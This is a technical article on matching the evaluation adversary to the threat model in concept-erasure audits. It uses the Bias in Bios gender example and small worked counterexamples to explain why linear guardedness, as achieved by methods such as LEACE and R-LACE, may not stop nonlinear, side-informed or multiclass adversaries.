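# Matching the evaluation adversary to the threat model in concept-erasure audits

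## What concept erasure does and what an audit of it tests

Concept erasure is a family of methods that edit the internal vectors of a machine-learning model so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. The edit should otherwise leave the vectors unchanged, because other programs still need them. Some researchers erase concepts to build classifiers that do not use gender or race in their decisions. Others remove a concept and check whether the network's behaviour changes, to find out whether the network relies on it. More recently, these methods have come up in privacy, where an institution wants to share vectors instead of the images or texts they were computed from.

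An audit of an eraser checks whether the attribute is gone. Usually the auditor trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the edited vectors and checks whether it does better than guessing. The result depends on the classifier and how the auditor scores it, and both choices reflect an assumption about who will try to recover the attribute once the vectors are in use.

### Gender in biographies

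Much of this literature uses the same test case, the *Bias in Bios* dataset. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it from 397,340 English biographies in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each begins with a sentence that names the occupation, and the task is to predict that occupation from the remaining text. In their made-up example, the classifier receives only the text after "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of work in weight loss surgery and patient education. The researchers also gave each biography a binary gender label based on its pronouns, which they call a simplification.

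One way to keep gender out of the prediction is to delete first names and words such as "she" and "his" before the classifier reads the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues prepared a version of their data this way. Deletion removes only the words on the list, so the name of a women's college would stay in. Concept erasure works one step later, on the numbers a model computes from the text.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the most widely used linear erasure method, runs each biography through the language model BERT, whose last layer produces one vector for the whole text. That vector is the representation, X. The concept Z is gender, and the task label Y is profession. An eraser is a function h that edits X, and h(X) is the erased representation. Two kinds of classifier then take h(X) as input. A task head predicts profession, which is the legitimate use of the representation. The other is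 a probe, which the auditor trains only to test whether it can predict gender.

The task head may have been trained before the eraser was added. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe a classification network as an encoder followed by one linear layer, and they place the eraser between the two. The linear layer was trained on vectors that still contained gender, so they then freeze the encoder and refit the linear layer on erased vectors. A frozen head and a retrained head can use the same h(X) differently.

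### Why "erased" needs a family and a loss

Whether a concept has been erased depends on which predictors are allowed and what counts as predicting well. In an invented example, an eraser leaves a single number for each biography, and half of the biographies are of women. Every woman's number is 0. Three quarters of the men have the number 1 and the rest have −3, so the men's average is also 0. Logistic regression on these numbers gives every biography the same 50% chance of being a woman's. A cut-off that labels every number above one half as a man's is also a linear rule, but it classifies 87.5% of the biographies correctly. A rule that checks whether the number is exactly 0 classifies all of them correctly.

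In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a predictive family, V, as the set of functions an observer may choose from, such as all linear classifiers. Each function takes a vector, or no input, and returns a probability for every value of the concept. The family must satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If a function in the family outputs certain probabilities for some vector, the family must also contain a function that outputs those same probabilities for every vector. This means an observer can always ignore the vector and make a constant guess.

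V-information measures how much the vector helps an observer of this kind:

I_V(h(X) → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h(X))

Here H_V(Z | h(X)) is the lowest expected log loss that members of V can reach with the erased vector, and H_V(Z) is the lowest they can reach without it. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. If women and men are equally common, the best constant prediction has a loss of one bit per biography. If the best member of V always assigns 80% probability to the correct gender when given the vector, its loss is about 0.32 bits, so the V-information is about 0.68 bits.

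An eraser aims for a condition called guardedness. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, say that h guards the representation, up to a tolerance ε, when I_V(h(X) → Z) is below ε. *LEACE* allows other losses. Under its definition, the erased representation guards Z if, for every loss in a stated class, no member of V achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case in which V contains all predictors of the form b + Ax, with matrix A and constant b, and the class contains all non-negative losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared error and log loss.

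The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy jumps when a prediction crosses a threshold. *Null It Out*, an earlier paper, uses "linearly guarded" differently, to mean that no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the majority class. The invented numbers above are linearly guarded in the sense of *LEACE* but fail the older definition by a wide margin. The guarantee also does not cover AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the group means are equal. In the example, a random man's number exceeds a random woman's with probability 0.75.

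Statistical independence is a much stronger condition. If h(X) and Z are independent, the distribution of erased vectors is the same for women and men, and no function of h(X), linear or not, predicts Z better than a constant guess. Xu and colleagues prove that independence makes V-information zero for every family V, and that when V contains all possible functions, V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only under independence. Their motivating example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages, which contain a great deal of mutual information about the enemy's plans but almost no information that a reader without the key can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations, which can have high total information but low usable information when the encoding is strongly nonlinear.

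Processing data never increases its mutual information with a concept, but it can increase its V-information about that concept, as decrypting a message does. In the one-number biographies, taking the absolute value leaves women at 0 and moves men to 1 or 3, so logistic regression can then separate them without error. A vector that guards gender against linear predictors may therefore stop doing so after one more nonlinear step.

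In practice an auditor holds a finite sample and one trained probe, and the probe gives evidence of unequal strength in the two directions. If it beats the constant guess on biographies that it did not see in training, gender is readable from the vectors, and that settles the matter. If it fails, the family may lack the right function, or the training may have missed it, or there may have been too few examples. Xu and colleagues bound this last source of error. When the log-probabilities lie between −B and B, an estimate from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, off by no more than

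4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how readily the family fits random noise. Richer families need more data for the same precision. For a linear probe the bound is manageable, whereas mutual information itself is notoriously hard to estimate from high-dimensional vectors. So the condition that would protect against everybody is also the one that an auditor is least able to verify.

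### LEACE and the equal-means condition

Linear guardedness has a simple characterisation, which *LEACE* was the first to prove. Provided that every value of Z has positive probability, the following are equivalent:

- h(X) linearly guards Z;
- the mean of h(X) is the same for every value of Z;
- every coordinate of h(X) has zero covariance with Z;
- the average output of every linear predictor is the same for every value of Z.

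That equal means are sufficient follows from Jensen's inequality, which for a convex function says that the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor b + A·h(X) and any convex loss L. Averaging first within each gender and then over genders gives

```
E[ L(b + A·h(X), Z) ]  ≥  E[ L(b + A·E[h(X) | Z], Z) ]     (Jensen, within each value of Z)
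                       =  E[ L(b + A·E[h(X)], Z) ]         (equal means)
```

The last line is the loss of a predictor that returns the constant b + A·E[h(X)] for every biography, so the linear predictor does no better than the best constant guess. *LEACE* uses log loss to prove the converse. If a constant guess is optimal, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero at zero weights, which implies that the group means must be equal. The covariance condition then follows because the covariance of a coordinate with the indicator for "woman" equals the share of women times the difference between the women's mean and the overall mean.

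Many edits satisfy the condition. Setting every vector to zero would, and would ruin the prediction of profession. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves equal means with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors:

h(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is the whitening transformation, computed from the covariance matrix of X, and its pseudoinverse W⁺ undoes the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with Z. For binary gender, there is at most one such direction.

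The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. It first subtracts the average vector from x. It then whitens the result, rescaling and rotating it so that all directions have variance one and no two are correlated. Projecting the whitened vector onto the gender direction isolates the part that covaries with gender. The formula then unwhitens this part to return it to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from x.

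Whitening matters because features are usually correlated. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, where the first is a fair coin flip of ±1, independent of gender, and the second is the first plus gender, also coded ±1. Only the second coordinate covaries with gender. An orthogonal projection deletes it, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which removes gender equally well with a mean squared change of 1. The result is an oblique projection. The guardedness condition determines only which directions must be removed, so LEACE can use the projection that changes the vectors least.

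The theorem applies to a distribution, but anyone who fits LEACE has only a sample. He and colleagues note that group means therefore coincide exactly on the data used for fitting, and only approximately, if at all, on new data. A logistic probe trained to its optimum on the fitting data returns a constant by construction, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. That score confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure leakage on other biographies.

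### Other erasers

INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, is the older method, from *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects all vectors onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, which removes the component the classifier used. It repeats this with a new classifier each round until no linear classifier beats always guessing the majority class. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension.

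*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, which uses a minimax game instead. A linear predictor is trained to lower its loss on gender, while a projection that can remove only k dimensions is trained to raise that loss. The method alternates between updating the two, and it searches a relaxed, convex set of matrices because the set of true projections is hard to optimise over. For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the single direction in which the vectors covary with the concept. INLP's first direction generally differs from this one, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

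Nonlinear erasers are meant to guard against wider families of predictors. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) run the R-LACE game in a larger feature space, which may for example contain products of the original coordinates, and then train a small network to map the edit back to the original space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that this protects only against predictors that are linear in the chosen feature space. Their method, Obliviator, is meant to make the erased vector fully independent of the concept. It trains a sequence of encoders to shrink the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the erased vector and functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, this criterion is zero exactly when the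 two are independent, so it is a nonlinear counterpart of the zero-covariance condition in LEACE. Training is not guaranteed to reach zero, since it has no closed-form solution and must also preserve profession, and nonlinear attackers have defeated several erasers designed to stop them.

### Six adversaries

A threat model specifies what an adversary receives, knows, wants, and can train or change. Papers on erasure often leave it implicit, but He and colleagues describe one for a hospital that releases vectors of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. An honest recipient gets the erased vectors with the diagnoses of the training cases and fits a model to predict the diagnosis. An attacker, perhaps another hospital in the same project, knows from its own records which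 of its patients had a tube, trains a model on those patients' vectors, and infers whether the other patients had one. It does not need the eraser to do this. He and colleagues consider separately an attacker who also knows the diagnoses and one who does not.

The biographies example allows a longer list of adversaries. An "adversary" here is anything that might use what remains of the concept Z after erasure, even parts of a network that have no aims. Examples are a task head fitted before the erasure and the network's later layers, when the eraser is applied in the middle of the network or, as *LEACE* also tries, at every layer.

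| Adversary | What it receives | What it can train or change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task classifier | h(X) | Nothing; its weights date from before the erasure |
| Retrained task classifier | h(X), with Y for the training cases | A new task head, fitted on erased vectors |
| Nonlinear attacker | h(X), with Z for some of the cases | A probe of any form, such as a multilayer network or a kernel classifier |
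| Attacker with side information | h(X) and the task label Y, with Z for some of the cases | A probe that uses both, or a separate probe for each profession |
| The network's own later layers | h(X) in place of X, partway through the computation | Nothing; they apply the nonlinear functions that they learned before the erasure |
| Someone who can change the weights | The model, the eraser and data for further training | The layers before and after the eraser, and the eraser itself |

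## When passing one test implies passing another

An auditor with six possible adversaries can test against the strongest alone only if an eraser that stops it must also stop the others. For many pairs of adversaries, stopping one does not guarantee stopping the other. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in computer security. It compares five kinds of attack on the training data of machine-learning models, such as guessing whether a particular record was in the data. For every ordered pair of attacks, it either proves that protection against the first implies protection against the second, or constructs a system that withstands the first and fails completely against the second. The same approach works for erased vectors, and most of the counterexamples need only four points in a plane.

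### What a threat model has to fix

Salem and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, access to the model, auxiliary information, resource limits and measure of success. For erased vectors, an auditor has to settle seven things.

| Component | What the auditor states |
|---|---|
| Observations | The erased vectors, only a classifier's predictions, or the weights as well |
| Side information | Anything else the adversary knows about the cases, such as each person's profession |
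| Time of training | Before the erasure, on X, or after it, on h(X) |
| Function family | Linear rules, networks of a given size, or any function |
| Labelled data | How many erased vectors come with a known Z, and from which population |
| Power to modify | Nothing, its own classifier, or the layers around the eraser and the eraser itself |
| Goal | Which cases and which values of Z it is after, and what score, against what baseline, counts as success |

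An attacker's advantage depends on the baseline, which Salem and colleagues define as the success rate the attacker would have from prior knowledge alone. They measure the advantage as (p − G) / (1 − G), where p is the rate of correct guesses and G is the baseline. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the people guesses gender correctly 50% of the time without the vectors and 70% with them, for an advantage of 0.4. An attacker who knows everyone's profession might go from 90% to 92%, and so be right more often but gain less from the vectors, with an advantage of 0.2.

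When an attacker succeeds only by learning something new, one who already knows more can be easier to stop. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) discusses an example it credits to Askarov and Chong. A program is allowed to output a secret number once, but keeps printing it after the permission ends. If a violation means that an observer learns something new, the program is secure against an observer with a perfect memory, who already knows the number, but not against one who has forgotten the first output and learns the number again. An auditor who measures gains in knowledge therefore can't assume that passing a test against the best-informed attacker means passing against the others.

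### Four points

Let X take each of the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with probability 1/4. Let Z be 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ. The two points with Z = 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the two with Z = 0. The group means are equal, so X linearly guards Z, and LEACE would return these vectors unchanged.

A previously trained task head might output "yes" when x₁ > 0. It would then output "yes" at one of the two points with Z = 1 and one of the two with Z = 0. Because the rate is 50% in both groups, the head's outputs give no information about Z.

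A logistic probe fitted to predict Z does no better than a constant guess, because the group means are equal. It gives every point a probability of 50% and has a log loss of one bit.

### Implications that hold

Suppose two adversaries observe the same data, the auditor scores both with the same loss against the same constant guess, and one adversary's family of functions contains the other's. If no function in the larger family beats the constant guess, then no function in the smaller family does either. For example, an eraser that guards against small neural networks also guards against linear predictors, provided the networks can represent every linear function.

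The condition on the constant guess is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family cannot raise the best achievable loss, with or without the vector. But V-information is the difference between these two losses, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the functions in a family may output only 90% or 10%, Z is balanced, and following the vector gives the right answer 60% of the time. The best loss is 1.74 bits without the vector and 1.42 bits with it, so the V-information is 0.32 bits. Adding the constant guess of 50% to the family lowers both losses to 1 bit and the V-information to zero. Zero V-information for a larger family therefore doesn't guarantee zero for a smaller family within it. *LEACE* rules this out by requiring every family to contain all constant guesses.

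A classifier fitted before the erasure is a single function, so a guarantee for its family covers it. But passing a test against that one classifier does not imply passing against the whole family. For example, suppose we add a third coordinate to the four points that is 1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0. LEACE replaces this coordinate with its average, 0, and leaves the other two unchanged. A network that the attacker fitted before the erasure may have relied entirely on the third coordinate, in which case it now gives the same answer for every point. If the attacker refits the network after the erasure, it can learn a function of x₁ and x₂ that gives Z exactly.

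This reasoning applies to the best function in a family, which training may not find. A lookup table is as flexible as a classifier can be, but it can't learn the label of a point without a labelled example there, and covering all four points takes 8.3 random examples on average. An auditor who finds nothing with a large network and a small sample still has to run the linear probe.

Independence gives the broadest guarantee. If h(X) is independent of Z, then so is anything computed from h(X) alone, including a prediction, a later layer's output, or the output of a network with entirely new weights. *LEACE* offers a weaker version of this rule for limited families of classifiers. If no classifier in the family can beat a constant guess, then a network that takes the vector as input cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network.

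### Accuracy can rise when the loss cannot fall

The rule that answers "the signs differ" when x₁ + x₂ > −1 and "the signs agree" otherwise is right at three of the four points and wrong only at (1, 1). No linear rule gets all four right, because its score would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and zero or negative at the other two points. Both pairs have the origin as their midpoint, so the score there would have to be both positive and not positive. The maximum accuracy is therefore 75%.

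Fitting the probe with log loss keeps it from finding this rule. If the rule's margin is the distance of x₁ + x₂ from the threshold, positive where the answer is correct and negative where it is wrong, then the margin is 1 at each of the three correct points and −3 at (1, 1). These margins give a loss of 1.44 bits, above the 1 bit of the constant guess, because the confident mistake at (1, 1) adds more loss than the three correct answers remove.

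Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the gap between loss and accuracy with a different case, a linear classifier that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half. It is never wrong, but its loss is almost that of a constant guess. Multiplying its weights by a large number would bring the loss close to zero, so these vectors would not be guarded against the linear family as a whole. No rescaling removes the gap on the four points. The result also depends on the choice of family. Their theorem on binary classifiers assumes linear classifiers that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9, this family extracts 0.79 bits about Z from the four points, while ordinary logistic regression extracts none.

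If the 75% rule were a task head, it would output "differ" at every point with Z = 0 but at only half of the points with Z = 1, even though the average of x₁ + x₂ is zero in both groups. The "statistical parity" that *LEACE* proves for linear predictors concerns the average score and does not extend to decisions made by thresholding the score. AUROC does not detect this disparity either, because a random point with Z = 1 has a higher score than a random point with Z = 0 exactly half of the time.

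The rule also identifies (−1, −1) as a point with Z = 1 and has no false positives, so it finds half of that group with certainty. Whether this counts as a breach depends on the goal. Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands (2011), in *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies*, distinguish hiding a fact from hiding the answer to a question. In their example, a person may be willing to let an insurance company learn that they are not HIV positive, but not that they are. Someone who sees only the rule's answers can sometimes confirm that the signs agree, but never that they differ.

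For a balanced concept, accuracy is in principle the strictest test. If no linear rule, at any threshold, is right more than 50% of the time, then every such rule gives "yes" at the same rate in both groups, so the groups have the same distribution along every direction. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, their full distributions are then identical, so h(X) is independent of Z. This argument requires the maximum accuracy to be exactly 50%, however. If X consists of twenty random signs and Z records whether the number of minus signs is even, no linear rule is right more than about 59% of the time, but counting the minus signs gives Z without error. The argument also requires the concept to be balanced. If 10% of people have Z = 1 and a vector raises that probability to 40% for some of them, Z = 0 is still the better guess for everyone, so accuracy doesn't change.

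### More computation can make the concept readable

A ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to compute

|x₁ + x₂| = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. A linear probe on this one number predicts Z with 100% accuracy. The V-information for linear predictors has gone from zero to one bit, while the mutual information was one bit all along. Xu and colleagues count such gains in favour of their measure, because they explain why networks compute features at all.

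The extra computation can be as simple as picking the largest of four numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier with four classes, one per quadrant of the plane, and the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each score is linear in X, so a linear probe on all four learns nothing about Z. But the quadrant that contains the point always has the largest score, so the predicted class reveals whether the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, reveals nearly as much. At (1, 1) it assigns the correct quadrant a probability of 78%, or 99.5% if the scores are three times as large. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a general version for multiclass classifiers.

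An auditor who tested only the head "x₁ > 0" would find no leak in its predictions, but could not conclude anything from that about this second classifier, which reads the same vectors.

### Side information

Suppose a linear reader is given the sign of x₁. If x₁ is positive, Z = 1 when x₂ > 0, and if x₁ is negative, Z = 1 when x₂ < 0. One linear rule for each sign therefore gives Z exactly.

The sign of x₁ doesn't reveal the group on its own, since x₁ is positive for half of each group. An adversary that can compute any function of X gains nothing from being told the sign, because it already has x₁. A linear adversary can use the sign to identify every point's group, but only if it may fit a separate rule for each sign. If it instead appends the sign to the vector as a third coordinate and fits one linear probe, the new coordinate duplicates x₁, so the group means are still equal and the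 probe still returns 50% for every point. A threat model therefore has to specify both the side information and how the adversary may use it.

Full independence does not protect against this kind of adversary. Suppose an eraser deletes x₁ and releases only x₂. Because x₂ is positive for half of each group, it is independent of Z, and no network of any size can recover Z from it. But anyone who learns the sign of x₁ from another source can compare the two signs and recover Z for every case. Del Tedesco and colleagues describe a program with the same structure. It reads a secret, combines it with a random key using exclusive-or, and then overwrites the key. An observer who sees only the final state of the memory can deduce nothing about the secret, so the program has erased it for that observer, but not for one who also saw the key. In the four-point example, x₁ is the key and x₂ is the encrypted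 message.

The opposite can happen too. If the erased vector contained only a person's profession, it would reveal gender to the extent that men and women work in different professions, but it would not help anyone tell women from men within one profession. He and colleagues show that an attacker's AUROC over all cases and its AUROC among cases with the same task label don't bound each other.

If the pair (h(X), Y) is independent of Z, then h(X) carries no information about Z, whether or not the attacker also has Y. But this condition also requires Y to be independent of Z. Profession and gender are not independent, and an eraser that edits only the vectors can't change that.

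### A partial order

Del Tedesco and colleagues represent an attacker as a division of all possible runs of a system into groups that look the same to it. An attacker with finer groups observes more, but many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked this way. On the four points, an attacker who sees only x₁ can separate left from right, and one who sees only x₂ can separate top from bottom. Neither division refines the other, and neither attacker learns anything about Z. If they share what they saw, they can separate all four points and know Z.

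Their attackers have unlimited computing power, so they differ only in what they observe. An eraser's adversaries also differ in the functions they can compute and in how the auditor scores them, so even more pairs can't be ordered. In the diagram, Z is balanced, Y is the sign of x₁, and every adversary succeeds by beating the same constant guess. An arrow leads from one adversary to another if stopping the upper one guarantees stopping the lower one. The percentages are the share of correct guesses of Z on the four points.

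```
                    any function of h(X) and Y (100%)
                      |                           |
                      v                           v
         any function of h(X) (100%)     one linear rule per value
          |            |          |        of Y, log loss (100%)
          v            v          v                  |
      quadrant    thresholded   two ReLU units,      |
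       label     linear rules   log loss (100%)      |
       (100%)       (75%)         |                  |
          |            |          |                  |
          v            v          v                  v
       head "x1 > 0" (50%)      one linear rule, log loss (50%)
```

The arrow on the far right depends on the shared baseline. If the auditor compared the attacker who knows Y with the best guess from Y alone, as in the test for leakage within a profession, that arrow would no longer hold, because equal means within every profession do not guarantee equal overall means when women and men work in different professions.

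The diagram excludes adversaries who can alter the eraser or the layers before it, because every arrow assumes that the adversary receives the same h(X) that the auditor tested. Only passing the test against the adversary at the top of the diagram implies passing the tests against all the others, but no eraser can stop that adversary when the task label is associated with the concept.

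## A fixed task classifier and what its predictions reveal

Suppose a job site uses BERT to encode each biography as a vector, erases gender from the vector, and passes the result to a task head that predicts a profession. Outsiders see only the predicted profession and can't change the head, so anything they learn about gender must come from the prediction. Of the adversaries in the diagram, this one sees the least.

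The classifier head may keep its weights from before the erasure, or its owner may have trained it on erased vectors to predict professions and then fixed the weights. Both heads are linear and fixed, but test results for one don't apply to the other.

### What a frozen head can read

A linear head for a yes/no task computes a score, w·h(x) + b, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its answers depend on the erased vector h(x) only through this score. If the score has the same distribution for women and men, the answers are independent of gender, whatever else the vector contains.

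For example, suppose the first of three coordinates is a task signal unrelated to gender, while the second and third are both 1 for women and −1 for men. A frozen head adds the first two coordinates. If an eraser sets the second coordinate to zero, the head's output is just the task signal, so the head passes. A linear probe can still read gender from the third coordinate without error. If the owner refits the head, and gender helps to predict the task label, the new head will put weight on the third coordinate.

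A head with more classes uses more directions, but usually still a small part of the vector. A head for 28 professions predicts the one with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter, and these depend on at most 27 directions. BERT-base produces vectors with 768 dimensions, so at least 741 have no effect on the predictions, and a test of the frozen head can't detect gender in any of them.

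*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al.) describes an earlier privacy method that removes directions a trained classifier ignores. This deletes information the task doesn't need, with little loss of accuracy. But if the classifier relies on gender, that information stays in the vector and can still affect the predictions.

### Erasers that remove the same directions

The choice of eraser can affect a frozen head's predictions even when it makes no difference to those of a retrained head. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces an eraser called SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it reduces the covariance between the vector and the concept to zero, but it also leaves the covariance between the vector and the task label unchanged. Among the linear erasers that do both, it changes the vectors least.

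The two-coordinate example from the explanation of LEACE shows the difference. The first coordinate, x₁, is a coin flip of ±1, and the second is the coin flip plus gender, also coded ±1. Suppose the task label, again ±1, has a covariance of 0.5 with the coin flip and 0.25 with gender, so its covariance with the second coordinate is 0.75. SPLINCE keeps that value by replacing the second coordinate with 1.5x₁. A frozen head that reads only the second coordinate therefore produces different scores after LEACE and after SPLINCE.

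| Eraser | Erased vector | Score of the frozen head | Smallest sum of squared weights that gives the score x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (x₁, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | x₁ | 0.5 |
| SPLINCE | (x₁, 1.5x₁) | 1.5x₁ | 0.31 |

If the head predicts "yes" when its score is above 1.2, it predicts "yes" for nobody after orthogonal projection or LEACE, and for half of the people after SPLINCE.

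All three erasers remove the same direction, because under each one, two people who differ only in the second coordinate end up with the same erased vector. Holstege and colleagues prove that erasers which remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once the owner retrains a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because an invertible linear map, plus a constant, turns one eraser's output into the other's. A head can therefore compute the same scores from either output by using different weights, so training leads to the same best score.

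The argument no longer holds with regularisation. The last column of the table shows that the same score incurs a smaller penalty after SPLINCE than after LEACE, so training may produce different predictions. This is easy to miss because some widely used software, such as scikit-learn's logistic regression, applies a penalty by default. An auditor who compares these erasers only through retrained heads may find no difference, or one caused by the penalty. Neither result shows how a frozen head would behave.

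### Yes/no predictions

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues show how much a prediction can reveal about the concept when the vector is guarded against log-linear models, their term for logistic regression and its multiclass version, softmax regression. Their theorem for yes/no predictions uses the restricted family from the previous section, whose members can output only the probabilities δ and 1 − δ. If this family extracts less than ε bits about a binary concept from h(X), it also extracts less than ε bits about the concept from the yes/no prediction of any linear head on h(X).

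The proof rests on how little anyone can do with a yes/no answer. A person who wants to guess gender from it has four options:

- always guess "woman";
- always guess "man";
- guess "woman" after a "yes" and "man" after a "no";
- do the reverse.

Each of these is also a linear rule on the erased vector. A rule with zero weights gives the two constant guesses, the head's own weights give the third option, and the same weights with their signs reversed give the fourth. So anyone who sees the vector and may use any linear rule can do everything that someone who sees only the head's answer can. This requires only that no vector lies exactly on the head's boundary. The argument doesn't depend on how the owner chose the weights, so it covers both frozen and retrained heads.

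The theorem is weaker than it sounds because LEACE and R-LACE guard against ordinary log-linear models, which doesn't ensure that the restricted family extracts nothing. For example, ordinary logistic regression can't extract the concept from the four points of the previous section, but the restricted family with δ = 0.9 extracts its 0.79 bits even from the predictions of a head that outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > −1.

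The other weakness appears when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 10% of people have Z = 1, and the head predicts "yes" for 40% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Only 31% of the people with a "yes" have Z = 1, so the best guess is Z = 0 for either prediction. The restricted family therefore extracts nothing from these predictions, even though the rate of "yes" differs by 30 percentage points between the two groups.

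Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference in rates itself. It requires both groups to be equally large and defines guardedness by accuracy, so that no linear rule predicts Z with an accuracy of more than ½ + ε. Let d be the difference between the rates of "yes" in the two groups. Using the head's answer as a guess for Z then gives

```
accuracy  =  ½ · P(yes | Z = 1)  +  ½ · (1 − P(yes | Z = 0))  =  ½ + d/2
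```

when group 1 has the higher rate, and reversing the guess gives the same result when group 0 does. The guess is a linear rule, so d/2 is at most ε and d is at most 2ε. The paper's measure of the gap adds the difference in "yes" rates to the difference in "no" rates, which is equally large, so the bound reads 4ε.

The head x₁ + x₂ > −1 reaches this limit. Its accuracy of 75% is the highest possible on the four points, so ε is 0.25. The "yes" rates in the two groups differ by 0.5, and so do the "no" rates. These differences add up to a gap of 1, which equals 4ε.

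The bound requires only that Z be balanced overall, so it still holds if, for example, nearly all the nurses are women. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes similar earlier results, in which two research teams bounded the disparate impact of a decision rule by its balanced error rate as a predictor of the sensitive attribute. The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, and for a yes/no rule it equals ½ − d/2 whatever the group sizes. An auditor with unbalanced data can therefore keep the bound by replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' accuracies.

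The guarantee applies to one head at a time. If a company uses one head that outputs the sign of x₁ and another that outputs the sign of x₂, neither output alone reveals Z, but anyone who sees both outputs for the same person knows Z.

### Heads with more than two classes

A multiclass head can do the same thing on its own. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues argued that a final linear layer trained on linearly guarded vectors "cannot take Z into account" when it predicts the task label. The 2022 paper corrects this claim, which holds for the class scores but not for the predicted class. Each comparison between two scores is a linear rule, and the head predicts a class only if its score is higher than every other, so the region where it predicts that class is an intersection of half-spaces. The head can therefore separate groups that no single linear rule can.

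In the general construction, several hyperplanes through the origin divide the space into regions. The paper calls these Voronoi regions and assumes that all points in the same region have the same value of Z. Building a head that outputs each point's region takes three steps.

1. For each hyperplane k, take a vector θₖ perpendicular to it. The sign of θₖ·x then shows on which side of the hyperplane a point x lies.
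2. For each region j, write down the sign sⱼ(k) that its points have for every hyperplane k.
3. Create one class per region, and give class j the weight vector α Σₖ sⱼ(k) θₖ, where α is a positive number.

For a point in region j, every term of class j's score is positive because the recorded signs match the point's signs. Every other region differs from region j in at least one sign, so its class has at least one negative term and a lower score. The head therefore always predicts the correct region, and increasing α brings the probability of that region's class as close to 1 as desired. A second log-linear model can then assign the right value of Z to each class, so the leakage approaches one bit, the maximum for a balanced concept.

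With the two coordinate axes as hyperplanes, this construction produces the four-class quadrant head from the previous section. For six points at the corners of a regular hexagon, with Z alternating between 0 and 1, it needs three lines and six classes. The two groups have the same mean, so the points are linearly guarded, and no yes/no linear rule classifies more than four of the six correctly. The six-class head identifies every point, so its predictions reveal Z completely.

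The theorem shows that such a head exists when the data have this structure, but not that training a head to predict professions would produce one.

### Possible and typical leakage

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both possibilities on *Bias in Bios*. They used R-LACE to erase gender from the BERT vectors. Log-linear models then predicted gender at most 2% more accurately than always guessing the majority gender.

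For yes/no tasks, they drew 15 random pairs of professions and trained a head to distinguish the two professions in each pair. They then trained a second log-linear model to predict gender from the head's answer alone, and estimated the V-information on held-out biographies. This estimate measures how much gender information leaks through the answers of an ordinary profession head.

To find out how much a head could leak about gender, they trained the head and the gender predictor together, with predicting gender as the only goal. Picking the highest score is not differentiable, so they left that step out during training and put it back for the test, which did not increase the loss. The labels from a head trained this way are whatever codes most help the gender predictor, and they no longer predict professions.

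For the 15 pairs, the adversarial heads leaked some gender information, but less than the original vectors contained. The paper attributes this leakage to R-LACE not generalising perfectly to new biographies. Thresholding may also have contributed, because R-LACE guards against ordinary log-linear models, while the researchers limited the outputs to two probabilities only after training. The profession heads leaked much less than the adversarial ones.

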